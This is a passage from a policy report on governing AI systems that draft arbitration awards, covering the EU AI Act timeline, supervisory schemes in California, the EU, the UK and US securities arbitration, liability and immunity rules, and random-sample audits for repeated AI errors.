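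### Should commercial arbitration be exempt?

Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira want the Commission to remove commercial arbitration from Annex III but keep consumer disputes covered. EU law has traditionally left arbitration procedure to national law and the parties, and they argue that experienced companies can negotiate their own safeguards. They also fear that compliance costs would leave the market to a few large providers. As a fallback, they suggest guidelines that exempt routine tools and concentrate on systems that affect the outcome.

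Their argument works best for two large companies with lawyers. It is much weaker for a small subcontractor that signs a general contractor's standard form, since the exemption would cover commercial disputes even when one side could not bargain. The parties also cannot easily negotiate the safeguards that matter most. Even a company with good lawyers cannot inspect the training data, and a flaw in the system may appear only across many cases.

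The full exemption also faces a legal obstacle. Under Article 7, the Commission can remove a use from the list only if it no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and its removal does not lower the overall level of protection. Those conditions would be hard to meet for systems that draft binding decisions. The Commission's draft moves towards the fallback, exempting proofreading and similar help while keeping award drafting on the list.

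### The delay until December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

The EU gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise providers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the high-risk standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

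It is uncertain whether the Omnibus postponed the right to an explanation in Article 86 along with the other duties. It postponed the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, so a party could argue that it already has the right. It probably has to wait, however, because the right concerns high-risk systems and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply yet.

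The Act has no special rule for arbitrations already under way in December 2027. A small case decided on documents should finish within months, but a large construction dispute that began this autumn could easily still be running. Its arbitrators might use AI for two years but have duties under the Act only for the final part. Appleton advises them to start keeping notes now of which tools they and their secretary use and for what, because nobody can create a reliable record afterwards. Appleton also suggests using five minutes of the first procedural meeting to record where each arbitrator lives.

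Some of those arbitrators may never owe the new duties. Article 111 exempts providers and deployers of high-risk systems that are already on the EU market when the rules begin to apply, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. A company could therefore launch an AI arbitrator in Europe in November 2027 and avoid most of the high-risk regime as long as it did not significantly change the design. The exemption probably would not last long, because replacing the underlying model with a better one might well count as a significant change, but it would give the company a reason to keep an older model in service.

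## Which public bodies can supervise AI dispute-resolution providers?

No public body appears to license AI arbitration specifically. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin, national authorities will supervise the AI systems, but they will not be responsible for checking who owns a provider or whether it seeks business from the companies that send it cases. Several public bodies already make such checks on providers of human dispute resolution, looking mostly at their ownership, staff and procedures. None of these bodies routinely tests whether a provider's decisions are right.

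Courts cannot supervise AI dispute-resolution providers, because a judge sees one award at a time and only if the loser challenges it. A 2009 scandal in the United States shows what judges can miss when they review awards individually.

### The National Arbitration Forum

In 2006 the National Arbitration Forum, a Minnesota company, handled about 214,000 consumer arbitrations. Most were claims by credit card companies and debt buyers against people they said owed them money. The card companies had named the Forum in their standard terms. On 14 July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the Forum for consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising.

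The Forum had told the public that it had no ties to either side. Swanson alleged that funds run by Accretive, a New York investment firm, had bought into the Forum's business while controlling a debt collector, Axiant. Law firms linked to Axiant had filed more than half of the Forum's 2006 cases. Swanson also alleged that the Forum had privately urged card companies to name it in their contracts. Within a week the Forum agreed to stop taking new consumer cases. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement did not reopen old awards.

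A cardholder who lost in 2006 could not have learned any of this from the award. The arbitrator may never have heard of Accretive, and the three-month deadline for asking a court to annul the award had long passed by the time Swanson sued.

Since 2003 California has required arbitration companies to publish basic results of their consumer cases. In 2007 the campaign group Public Citizen used the Forum's figures to calculate that businesses won 94% of the decided cases. This was a warning sign but weak evidence of bias by itself, since many of the cardholders probably owed the money and never answered the claim. No agency was responsible for finding out whether bias explained part of the figure.

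Swanson acted under general consumer law, so the case rested on deception. The case would have been much weaker if the Forum had disclosed its owners. An AI provider that described its service honestly and then made the same mistake in thousands of awards might have deceived nobody, and an attorney general would have little basis to sue.

After the closure, millions of contracts still named the Forum, and federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a judge could appoint a substitute arbitrator or had to let the consumer go to court. A supervisor of AI arbitration would therefore also need powers milder than closure, such as ordering human arbitrators to finish pending cases.

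### California's voluntary certificate

Section 6173 of California's Business and Professions Code, in force since January 2025, requires the State Bar to create a certification program for arbitration and mediation providers and for individual practitioners. The State Bar is the public corporation that licenses the state's lawyers. Certification is voluntary, so a company like the Forum could offer arbitration without it.

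Under the original law, a provider could qualify by having its own complaints procedure. From January 2027, SB 574, which also bans arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, requires the State Bar or a professional organisation it approves to receive and investigate complaints. According to the final text on GovBuddy, a certified provider must hand over all relevant records on request, even confidential ones, except for privileged legal material and most records of mediations in which both sides have lawyers. The proceedings are private. If a violation is proven, the State Bar may publish the violator's name, the remedy and the general reason, but it doesn't have to.

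In the State Bar of California's *Preliminary Report and Recommendations* (2026), a 21-member working group proposed that a complaint could lead to a reprimand, extra training or loss of the certificate. The proposed outcomes do not include fines or compensation for the person who complained.

One of the proposed standards addresses a conflict of interest similar to the Forum's. In a consumer case, a certified provider would have to disclose whether anyone who owns more than 25% of it also has a financial interest in a party. If the consumer objected, the provider would normally have to withdraw. That rule alone might not have covered Accretive, because its other investment was in a collector working for the creditors, not in the creditors themselves. California's ethics rules for arbitrators would have been more likely to cover it, because their broader disclosure duties include ties to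 a party's lawyers.

The proposed standards for providers never mention AI, but they require a provider to respect its arbitrators' "independent professional judgment". A company that gives an arbitrator a finished award and a few days to check it arguably puts pressure on that judgment, though it could answer that the arbitrator remains free to rewrite the whole award.

A service with no human arbitrator may fall outside the program. The draft defines a practitioner as "a person who performs ADR services" and a provider organisation as one that offers the services of at least two practitioners. Fully automated arbitration has no practitioners, unless a company counts as its own practitioner. According to the legislative analysis, the complaints procedure was expected to cover "human and computer" arbitrators, but the draft's wording is narrower.

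Section 6173 also provides for higher levels of certification, but these may not reflect a provider's quality. The State Bar can therefore grant a higher level for extra ethics training, but probably not for more accurate draft awards.

The program depends heavily on complaints. Mediation Magazine's *Mediation Aspects of SB940 in California*, published on an American Arbitration Association site, reports that State Bar staff wanted to be able to open an investigation after an informal inquiry, without a written complaint. The working group rejected this in the summer of 2026, citing due process and the complainant's right to decide whether to proceed. Requiring a written complaint is reasonable when someone accuses an arbitrator of rudeness, but it works badly for AI errors, because a subcontractor who doesn't know why the award didn't account for its email has little to put in a complaint.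 The draft rules require the State Bar to keep records that would reveal patterns of complaints, which would help if enough people complained.

According to the State Bar of California, all but one of the people who drafted the provider standards held senior posts at provider organisations. They knew the business well, but they were writing rules for their own employers. An executive at Judicate West, a large Californian provider, told Daily Journal that the program "largely formalizes procedures we already follow". The executive was referring to the original law, before SB 574 took complaints away from the providers.

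The program is not yet running. The working group planned to keep meeting into the autumn. According to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its board must then seek another round of public comment on the proposal before adopting any rules. The first certificates are therefore unlikely before well into 2027.

### Certified bodies for disputes with online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives dispute-resolution bodies a stronger reason to seek approval. Under article 21, someone whose post Facebook has removed can take the dispute to any suitable body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage in good faith and pay the body's fees, while the user pays little or nothing. Neither side has to accept the result and the user can still sue, so this is not arbitration. But the regulator examines a body before platforms have to engage with it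 or pay its fees.

In Ireland that regulator is Coimisiún na Meán, the media commission. In *Article 21 Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement* (2024), the commission asks applicants for their share register, a corporate group diagram, agreements with funders, audited accounts and a sworn statement about where the money comes from. A regulator with these documents would probably have noticed Accretive's involvement. Applicants must also describe the technology they will use and report later changes "without undue delay". If an investigation finds that a body no longer meets the conditions, the regulator must revoke its certificate.

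The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, soon had a difficult case in Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin non-profit that started with a grant from a trust Meta had set up. The centre's three founding directors were also trustees of that trust. The regulator's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) describes how officials examined the terms of the grant, the employment contracts and the rules on conflicts of interest. They certified the centre in September 2024. In early 2025 one founding director left and three people without platform ties joined the board. The regulator cited these changes when it published its reasons.

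Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and the centre took 65 days on average to decide a dispute.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, because the platform did not send the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Against the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
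| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all the centre's decisions but only 59% of those in which someone looked at the content, so the first figure alone is badly misleading. An AI provider's totals could mislead in the same way if they combined awards that a human had reworked with awards that a human had merely approved.

Certifying a dispute body also does not make the platforms comply. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body that employs two of them. Content ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of TikTok cases, but in about 13% of cases on Meta's platforms.

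People still seem to make the decisions. Appeals Centre Europe describes review by an expert team and mentions no AI in its own decision-making, and the network it belongs to calls the process "human-led". The Act does not clearly require human decision-makers. A January 2026 question to the Commission in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) notes that article 20(6) bars platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means, but article 21 contains no such ban for the outside bodies. The Act's preamble refers to the "natural persons" who decide for them, so a body with no human decision-makers would probably struggle to get a certificate, though one whose staff signed AI drafts might not.

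The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has already checked one kind of AI, the machine translation that the centre uses for posts in languages its staff cannot read. It expects the centre to test the translations periodically and to hire human translators when the software falls short. The regulator set no error rate in its published reasons, but a duty to keep measuring a tool and to have people ready to replace it would suit an AI arbitrator well.

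Five-year certificates would be less suited to overseeing an AI provider, which could change its model many times before it had to reapply. Ireland issued another five-year certificate when it approved a second body in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Private firm to adjudicate on disputes under DSA* (2026).

### Consumer disputes in the EU and the UK

Under a 2013 EU directive on consumer disputes, national authorities approve dispute-resolution bodies that meet standards of expertise, independence, transparency and fairness. These bodies publish yearly reports, and an authority can delist one that does not correct a breach within three months. The directive also prevents traders from enforcing a clause, signed before the dispute arose, that takes away a consumer's right to go to court.

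The EU revised the directive in December 2025, and national laws should follow by 2028. The European Commission's original proposal let either party ask for a natural person to review the outcome of an automated procedure, and the adopted text appears to keep that right. Such a right improves on the American Arbitration Association's rules, under which nobody reviews the arbitrator's decision on the claims.

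The right may protect consumers less when a human signs an AI draft, because the provider can argue that a person has already reviewed the outcome. Consumers also have to know enough to invoke it. To avoid anchoring on the earlier outcome, the reviewer would have to start with the consumer's own documents, which the right does not clearly require.

The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further by barring anyone from resolving disputes about consumer contracts without accreditation, apart from exempt bodies such as the Financial Ombudsman Service. The minister responsible can delegate accreditation to another organisation. The criteria are general, including expertise, fairness and independence, and the Act leaves its starting date and much of the detail to ministers. Once the rules apply, a company that wanted to sell automated arbitration of consumer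 disputes would need accreditation before taking its first case. The Act covers only consumers, so it would not help a small British electrical firm in a dispute with its main contractor.

### Securities arbitration in the United States

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the most powerful American supervisor of arbitration. It oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers and runs the arbitration service that hears most investor claims against them. Brokers usually require their customers to arbitrate there.

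FINRA generally cannot change its arbitration rules until the SEC publishes the proposal, invites comments and approves it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself, inspect its operations and, in an extreme case, revoke its registration. FINRA publishes its awards in a free database, so an investor's lawyer can see how an arbitrator has ruled before. But the SEC does not rehear cases, so an investor who loses because the arbitrator overlooked a document is no better off than the Buffalo subcontractor.

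The Supreme Court has treated this supervision as a reason to trust the process. In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), investors argued that arbitration could not protect their rights under a federal securities statute. The Court enforced the arbitration clause for these claims by five votes to four, partly because the SEC had the power to ensure adequate procedures. American courts have since enforced many consumer arbitration clauses without a comparable supervisor.

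The table sets the five schemes side by side.

| Scheme | Who needs approval | What the supervisor checks | Who hears complaints about a provider | What the public can see | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California State Bar (planned) | Nobody; the certificate is optional | Ethics rules, training, disclosure of owners | The State Bar or a body it approves | Names of violators, if the State Bar chooses | Reprimand, training, loss of certificate |
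| EU Digital Services Act | Bodies that want platforms to cooperate and pay | Independence, funding, expertise, procedure | The regulator that certified the body | A list of certified bodies; some bodies' own reports | Loss of certificate |
| EU consumer directive | Bodies that want official listing | Expertise, independence, transparency, fairness | The national authority | The official list and yearly reports | Removal from the list |
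| UK 2024 Act | Almost anyone who resolves consumer contract disputes | Expertise, independence, fairness | The accrediting authority | Who has accreditation | Suspension or loss of the right to operate |
| SEC and FINRA | FINRA, for its registration and its rules | Rules before they take effect; operations afterwards | FINRA, with the SEC above it | Proposed rules, comments and awards | Censure, limits on activity, loss of registration |

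### What a supervisor would need to judge an AI system

If the provider in the Buffalo case replaced its AI model and the new one began to miss emails in long case files, these supervisors might not find out. The experiment with Lemon's customer complaints showed how much a single version change can matter.

The Irish rules come closest to requiring notice. A body must report changes related to the information in its application, including its technology, so a new model that drafts decisions would arguably count. The SEC would probably have to approve FINRA's first use of AI to draft awards, because the SEC's definition of a rule covers material aspects of how FINRA operates. It is less certain that FINRA would need approval to switch to a newer version later. The SEC's Regulation SCI is a useful precedent because it requires FINRA and the stock exchanges to report quarterly on material changes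 to their most important market systems. It probably doesn't cover arbitration software, but a similar duty would be simple to write.

Notice of a new version is of little use to a supervisor who cannot test it. The State Bar can demand records relevant to a complaint, which might include the prompts and logs from one case. It would learn more by running a set of old disputes through the same version that customers use. If an outside company supplies the model, the provider may have no right to let a supervisor test it, so the supervisor should require the supply contract to allow testing before approving the provider. The UK's accrediting authority is well placed to require this, because a consumer provider that refused could not operate.

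A supervisor also needs people who can understand the results. The State Bar's staff and advisers on this program are mainly lawyers and mediators, and section 6173 requires the program to fund itself from fees. If it hired engineers, certified providers would pay for them and uncertified competitors would not, so more rigorous AI testing would give providers a stronger reason not to seek certification. A compulsory scheme, public funding, or a testing laboratory shared by several regulators would avoid that problem.

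The authorities under the EU consumer directive could get much of the information they need by asking to see the technical documents that providers of award-drafting AI will already have to prepare for the AI Act. They should also record how often human review changes the automated outcome, and look at some of the cases, because a low rate could mean either that the outcomes are sound or that reviewers rarely question them.

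All five supervisors would also need a standard to apply. "Fair" and "expert" are workable criteria for assessing a human arbitrator with a CV, but they don't set a limit on how many documents an AI system may miss.

### Autonomy, independence and users who had no choice

Arbitration providers have a serious objection to public supervision. Two construction companies that want a quick AI decision on a $40,000 invoice should not need the state's permission. A regulator who can close a provider might also influence its decisions, perhaps without meaning to. Governments are often parties to arbitration, as Quebec's health service was in the Montreal case, and a provider might hesitate to rule against the state that licenses it.

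A few limits would reduce the danger. The supervisor could test the system on closed cases, stay out of pending ones, and have no power to change an award. A provider that loses its approval should be able to challenge that decision in an independent court. California's draft rules are weak on this point because the provider can only ask the State Bar to reconsider, and the State Bar's decision is final.

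The argument from autonomy also assumes that both sides chose the provider, but in the Forum's cases the banks chose it and the cardholders had no say. According to Swanson, the Forum competed for the banks' business by presenting itself as their ally. Checking such a provider therefore doesn't override any choice the cardholder made. The Digital Services Act has regulators check dispute bodies even though users choose one freely after a dispute begins, so it is hard to see why people who had no choice should get less protection.

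For two companies with lawyers, a voluntary certificate is probably enough, provided it reveals something about the quality of the AI. Consumers and employees have a much better claim to a compulsory scheme. It is less clear whether such a scheme should cover a three-person electrical firm that signed a general contractor's form. California's draft treats employees and medical patients as consumers but excludes small businesses. The EU and UK consumer schemes also exclude small businesses. A law could instead protect any party below a certain size that had to accept the other side's arbitration clause. That would be fairer, but it would lead to more arguments about who qualifies.

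In the United States, a state that required approval would also face the federal-law objection raised against California's delegation ban. The optional certificate largely avoids that objection. Congress could settle the issue by giving a federal agency the kind of power over consumer arbitration that the SEC has over FINRA.

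## Who pays for a wrong award?

In the United States and England, a company that loses money because an AI system drafted a bad award will usually bear the loss. A regulator can withdraw the provider's certificate, but that does not repay the company. The law protects arbitrators and arbitral institutions from most claims, and the institutions' own terms exclude most of the rest. An outside developer of the AI system has less protection, but a claim against it would face other obstacles.

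### Why arbitrators are hard to sue

If losing parties could sue the arbitrator, some arbitrators would decide timidly or favour the side with more money for lawyers. A court hearing the claim would also have to re-examine the original dispute to decide whether the arbitrator was wrong, so the award would no longer be final. The law firm Stevens & Bolton gives the same two reasons, impartiality and finality, for the English rule.

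American law gives arbitrators and the institutions that organise arbitrations very broad immunity. In *Corey v. New York Stock Exchange* (1982), an investor who had lost an arbitration sued the exchange that organised it, and a federal appeals court held that the exchange was as immune as a judge. Immunity covers even misconduct and fraud in an arbitrator's work as a decision-maker, according to the American response in the International Council for Commercial Arbitration's *Survey Responses on Arbitrator Immunity* (2026), in which practitioners described their own countries' law. Suing anyway can be expensive. In 2014 a federal judge in New York ordered a losing party's lawyer and law firm to pay $20,000 for bringing a hopeless claim against an arbitrator and the International Chamber of Commerce.

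English immunity is narrower, because section 29 of the Arbitration Act 1996 makes arbitrators liable for acts in bad faith, though not for carelessness. The Arbitration Act 2025 extended the protection, so arbitrators who resign are now liable only if the resignation was unreasonable, and they pay the costs of a court case to remove them only if they acted in bad faith. An arbitrator who distrusts an AI draft and has too little time to check it can therefore resign with less risk of liability than before.

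American courts make an exception to immunity for arbitrators who never decide. In a 2006 California case, an arbitrator withdrew without giving a reason, and the court let the claim against the arbitrator go ahead. A federal appeals court said in 1977 that an arbitrator who fails to decide "loses his resemblance to a judge". A losing party could argue that signing an unread AI draft is also a failure to decide. The argument would probably fail, because a judge who signs a law clerk's draft without reading it is still immune, and the arbitrator has at least issued an award.

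### Does immunity cover the institution's software?

When an institution supplies the system that drafts the award, American courts would look at the function it performed. The usual test, from *Pfannenstiel v. Merrill Lynch* (2007), is whether the claim "arises out of a decisional act".

The draft award is about as close to the decision as anything in an arbitration, which favours the institution's immunity. California courts protected the American Arbitration Association (AAA) in two cases in the early 1990s, reasoning that an arbitrator needs an institution much as a judge needs a court. American courts also protect law clerks who draft rulings. If a party cannot sue over a clerk's bad draft, it is hard to see why it should be able to sue over the AAA's. Without immunity, every losing party could contest the award by suing the institution instead of the arbitrator.

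But much of what could go wrong happens before any case begins, when the AAA chose the training awards, wrote the prompts, tested the system and decided to release it. In *Hopper v. AAA* (2017), a federal appeals court held that arbitral immunity did not cover a claim about the AAA's advertising, which was "distinct and distant" from an arbitrator's decision. A prompt is much closer to the award than an advertisement is, but the AAA writes it for all its cases at once, which is unlike anything a judge does.

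The AAA's own statements could also weaken its defence. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* assures customers that a human arbitrator "always decides" the outcome. Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026) notes that the AAA also signed a joint letter telling the European Commission that arbitral institutions "do not decide the merits of the dispute". An institution that does not decide has a weaker claim to a decision-maker's immunity. But these statements may not matter much, because American courts have long protected institutions for administrative work closely connected to the decision.

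A claim about a fault that affects many cases might get further. In 2010 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the National Arbitration Forum on immunity grounds, because the plaintiffs alleged bias and corruption that made every one of its arbitrations suspect. The parties settled before the court made a final ruling on immunity. A system that misreads the same payment clause in every case has a similarly wide effect, but through its provider's mistake rather than corruption. American courts would probably protect the AAA against a claim over one bad draft, but they might allow a claim that it released a version of its system it knew to be faulty.

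An English institution with a similar product would have less protection. Section 74 of the 1996 Act protects an institution when it appoints or nominates arbitrators, unless it acts in bad faith. The institution is also not liable for an arbitrator's mistakes merely because it made the appointment, but drafting an award is a different task. The institution could claim to be the arbitrator's agent, since section 29 also protects agents. However, an agent normally takes instructions, and an arbitrator on a platform like the AAA's does not choose the system or write its prompts.

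### The developer's position

QuantumBlack, which helped build the AAA's model, does not run cases or deal with the parties. The 2000 version of the Uniform Arbitration Act, which 22 states have adopted, protects organisations that sponsor or administer arbitrations or help appoint arbitrators. A company that only supplies software does none of these things, so it would have to rely on immunity that judges have developed.

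The most useful precedent against immunity for the developer is *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993). The US Supreme Court refused immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a trial transcript, because reporters do not exercise the kind of judgment that judges do. The developer could answer that its system does much more than a reporter, since it analyses the evidence and proposes a result. But that answer could endanger the award, because if the system exercised a judge's kind of judgment, the losing party would have a better argument that the arbitrator delegated the decision.

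The usual reason for giving arbitrators immunity is to keep the threat of lawsuits from influencing their decisions. This reason is weaker for a developer because software can't be intimidated, but it still applies because the developer can adjust the software. A developer sued mainly by large contractors, for example, could tune its system to rule in their favor more often.

### What the contract leaves

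An institution that lacks immunity may still avoid liability through its contract. In *Schorr v. AAA* (2022), a party sued the AAA for allegedly not telling her that it could end her case. The court found that immunity covered only one of her claims, but that the AAA's standard exclusion of liability barred the others, including one for false advertising. *Rethinking Arbitrator Immunity*, a 2026 journal article, identifies such one-sided waivers as a gap in accountability.

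A party with a contract claim would do best to rely on a specific promise. The American Arbitration Association's platform terms describe the reviewer as an experienced arbitrator "trained in AI arbitrator oversight". If the association assigned someone without that training, the party could prove a breach without arguing about the decision itself. But the exclusion in the AI rules covers any act or omission connected to the arbitration, so it would probably bar this claim too.

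The rules protect the AAA and the arbitrator but do not mention the developer. The American Arbitration Association's *Terms of Use* (2025) may protect the developer too, because they disclaim liability for AI output on behalf of the AAA's agents and licensors. They also cap total liability at the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months, which is $2,500 for a claimant with one case. Users must also accept sole responsibility for checking AI output before relying on it, but they never see the draft award, so they cannot check it.

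New York law governs the terms, and courts there do not enforce clauses that excuse gross negligence. If internal emails showed that the AAA had released a version that it knew misread payment clauses, a party might overcome the exclusion. But the party would first have to obtain the emails, and it would still have to overcome the AAA's immunity.

Even the fee is hard to recover. The American Arbitration Association keeps it once both sides have accepted the AI process. The American lawyers who answered the ICCA survey knew of one federal court that had made an arbitrator forfeit a fee, and that arbitrator had not issued a decision in almost six years.

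A negligence claim against the developer would avoid some of these clauses, but courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss when the two sides have no contract. New York makes an exception for close relationships. In 1989 its highest court let a school district sue engineers hired by its architects, because the engineers knew the district would rely on their reports. An AI developer knows that some parties will rely on its system, but not which ones. The developer could also blame the arbitrator who approved the draft, and who is immune.

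### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and does not require proof of carelessness. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Bauer explains that it includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Those rules would help a party that cannot see the system's prompts.

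But the directive does not cover money lost through a wrong award. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use. The preamble states that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. A three-person electrical company therefore cannot claim under the directive, and neither can a consumer who has lost only money.

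The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI. It abandoned the plan in February 2025, and Bauer knows of no successor. This has a limited effect because the directive would mainly have eased proof in claims that national law already allowed. A country that refused compensation for purely financial loss could have continued to do so.

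### A $60,000 mistake

Suppose a roofing contractor in Albany claims $60,000 from a hotel owner for extra work, and both agree to the AAA's AI process. Their contract requires written notice of delays within ten days. The system misreads the clause as covering extra work too, the arbitrator signs the draft award, and the contractor gets nothing.

Courts do not normally annul an award because the arbitrator misread a contract, so the contractor would need something more, such as proof that the arbitrator never reviewed the draft. Suppose it finds that proof and spends $12,000 on lawyers to get the award annulled. A new case costs it another $2,500 in fees and $8,000 for lawyers. If the contractor wins and each side bears its own costs, it collects its $60,000, but the error has cost it $22,500. The table shows what it could recover under New York law.

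| From whom | After annulment | If the award stands |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel owner | $60,000, if the contractor wins the second case | Nothing |
| Arbitrator | Nothing | Nothing |
| AAA | Probably nothing; at most $2,500 if the cap applies | Almost certainly nothing |
| Developer | Perhaps part of the $22,500, if a court rejects immunity and finds that the developer owed the contractor a duty | Almost certainly nothing |

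The contractor will more likely end up in the last column. If the award stands, a court would probably treat a claim for damages as an indirect attack on it, as the appeals court did in *Corey*. Even a developer without immunity could point to the award as proof that the hotel owner owed nothing. If a court annuls the award, the hotel owner could still go bankrupt before the second case ends, and the contractor would then lose the $60,000 as well.

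In France the contractor might recover some of the $22,500. Arbitrators' immunity there covers mistakes of judgment but not gross negligence, according to ICCA's French survey. In 2019 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered an arbitrator who had lacked impartiality to pay for a party's lawyers in a second arbitration, and parties have also recovered arbitrators' fees after an award was annulled. In 2009 the same court refused to let the ICC rely on its exclusion of liability against a claim that it had not scrutinised an award properly, because an institution cannot excuse itself from its essential obligation. Misreading the clause would still count as a mistake of judgment, but an arbitrator who signed a draft without reading it might be grossly negligent.

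### Ways to pay for mistakes

Spain has required liability insurance for arbitration since 2011, usually through the arbitral institution. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Liability Insurance in Arbitration*, an injured party can also sue the institution directly. The insurance was cheap at first because the Madrid bar association and the insurer Mapfre extended existing policies to arbitrators without raising premiums. This was probably because Spanish arbitrators are liable only for bad faith, recklessness or fraud, so insurers seldom have to pay. Insurance against AI mistakes that involve no such misconduct would cost more, and it would be useless until the law made someone liable for them. It may also be hard to buy because, as Bauer notes, insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

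A compensation fund could pay without proof of fault. If 2% of AI awards contained a serious system error and the average loss was $20,000, a levy of $400 per case would cover the payments and add 16% to the AAA's fee, before administrative costs. The 2% and $20,000 are guesses, since the AAA has published no error rate. Deciding which awards were wrong would be harder, because a fund that reconsidered every disputed clause would in effect give the parties the appeal they had given up. The fund could instead pay a limited sum for defects that the provider or a regulator had confirmed in a particular version of the system.

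Legislators could also make an institution's or developer's immunity conditional on logging each case and letting outsiders audit the system. Arbitrators would keep their immunity regardless, since they are the most likely to be influenced by the threat of lawsuits. Logging is cheap for a company that already runs a platform, but audits are expensive and would burden a start-up more than the AAA. Losing parties would also search the logs for gaps, so a provider should lose its immunity only for serious failures. A provider that met the conditions would still owe the contractor nothing, although the logs might help the contractor get the award annulled.

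Providers could also volunteer to pay. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that customers cannot observe whether human oversight works, so the only way a provider can prove that its oversight works is to promise to pay when it fails. Such a promise costs a provider more when its reviewers miss more mistakes.

The AAA could, for example, refund the fee and provide a free second decision, made without AI, if an independent arbitrator confirmed that the system had misread a document. The roofing contractor would then avoid the annulment case and the second filing fee, and the cost of the error would fall from $22,500 to $5,500. Both sides would have to agree to this before the first decision, because the hotel owner would have no reason to reopen a case it had won.

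## How could an outside body find faults that single cases hide?

An AI system can repeat the same mistake in every award it drafts until someone changes the system. Each losing party sees only its own award, and judges see only challenged awards, so the repetition can go unnoticed for years. An outside body that read even a fairly small random sample of a provider's awards would have a good chance of noticing it.

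### One hundred wrong awards

Suppose a provider's system drafts 5,000 awards in a year. In 2% of them, it makes the mistake from the Albany roofing case, treating a rule about notice of delays as if it also covered extra work, and the arbitrator signs all 100 wrong awards. If 5% of the losing parties in those cases go to court, five different judges may each see one award. A misread contract is not normally a ground for annulment, so the judges would probably uphold all five. No judge would know about the other four cases, and the remaining 95 losing parties would let the deadline for a challenge pass.

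Human arbitrators could also get 100 awards out of 5,000 wrong, but their mistakes would mostly have different causes and favour different sides. A roofing company with five disputes over extra work might unfairly lose one before human arbitrators, but all five before the faulty system.

When many decision-makers rely on one model, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture". According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user but leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would, because its failures coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies the same idea to institutions, which all make the same errors if they use the same model. In that case, the roofing company could not avoid the fault by naming a different institution in its next contract.

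### What a random sample can show

If 2% of awards contain the fault, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty award, and will include three on average. The chance that all 150 are free of the fault is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5%. The same sample size would work almost as well for a provider with 50,000 awards, because the chance of finding the fault depends on how common it is and hardly at all on the total number of awards.

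The reviewers also have to recognise a fault when they see it, and even trained reviewers can fail to, as the Los Angeles experiment with debt cases showed. If they notice only half of the faulty awards, the chance of finding one drops to 78%, and the sample has to double to 300 to restore the original chance.

If reviewers re-decide 300 awards and find no errors, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. A rate just under that limit could still mean almost 50 wrong awards a year. The limit applies only to the version of the system and the mix of disputes that the auditor sampled.

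A random sample is best for finding faults that nobody suspects. Once reviewers have identified the misread clause, they can search for contracts that contain it. If 500 of the 5,000 contracts do, one in five of those awards is wrong, and a sample of 14 would have a 95% chance of including a wrong award. The auditor could then check all 500 and identify nearly everyone who lost money.

If the auditor spreads the 150 awards evenly over the year, it will have read about 38 after three months, with only a 53% chance that at least one is faulty. By then, the usual deadline for seeking annulment will have passed for the parties who lost first. Testing a new version on old cases before its release would avoid this problem, because nobody would yet have lost a case decided by that version.

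### Re-deciding cases blind

The most direct test is to give the original case files to human arbitrators, who decide the cases without seeing the AI draft or the signed award. The auditor then compares the results. Reviewers who saw the award first would be open to the same automation bias as the arbitrator who signed it.

This kind of audit is expensive but affordable for a large provider. At a hypothetical $400 an hour, three arbitrators who each spent three hours on each of 150 files would cost $540,000, or $108 for each of the 5,000 awards. The auditor could save most of that by having one person decide every file and bringing in two more only where the result differed from the award.

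Some of those differences will be false alarms. If a reviewer disagrees with 5% of sound awards, a sample of 150 will produce about seven false alarms along with the three real faults. The reviewer can still recognise the shared fault, because the three faulty awards would all misread the same clause, while the false alarms would probably concern seven different things.

The auditor should also mix in awards that humans wrote without AI, and remove anything that shows which are which. If the reviewers reject 6% of the human awards and 5% of the AI awards, the AI system is probably no worse than the people it replaces, though it may still have a fault worth fixing.

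### Running the same case again

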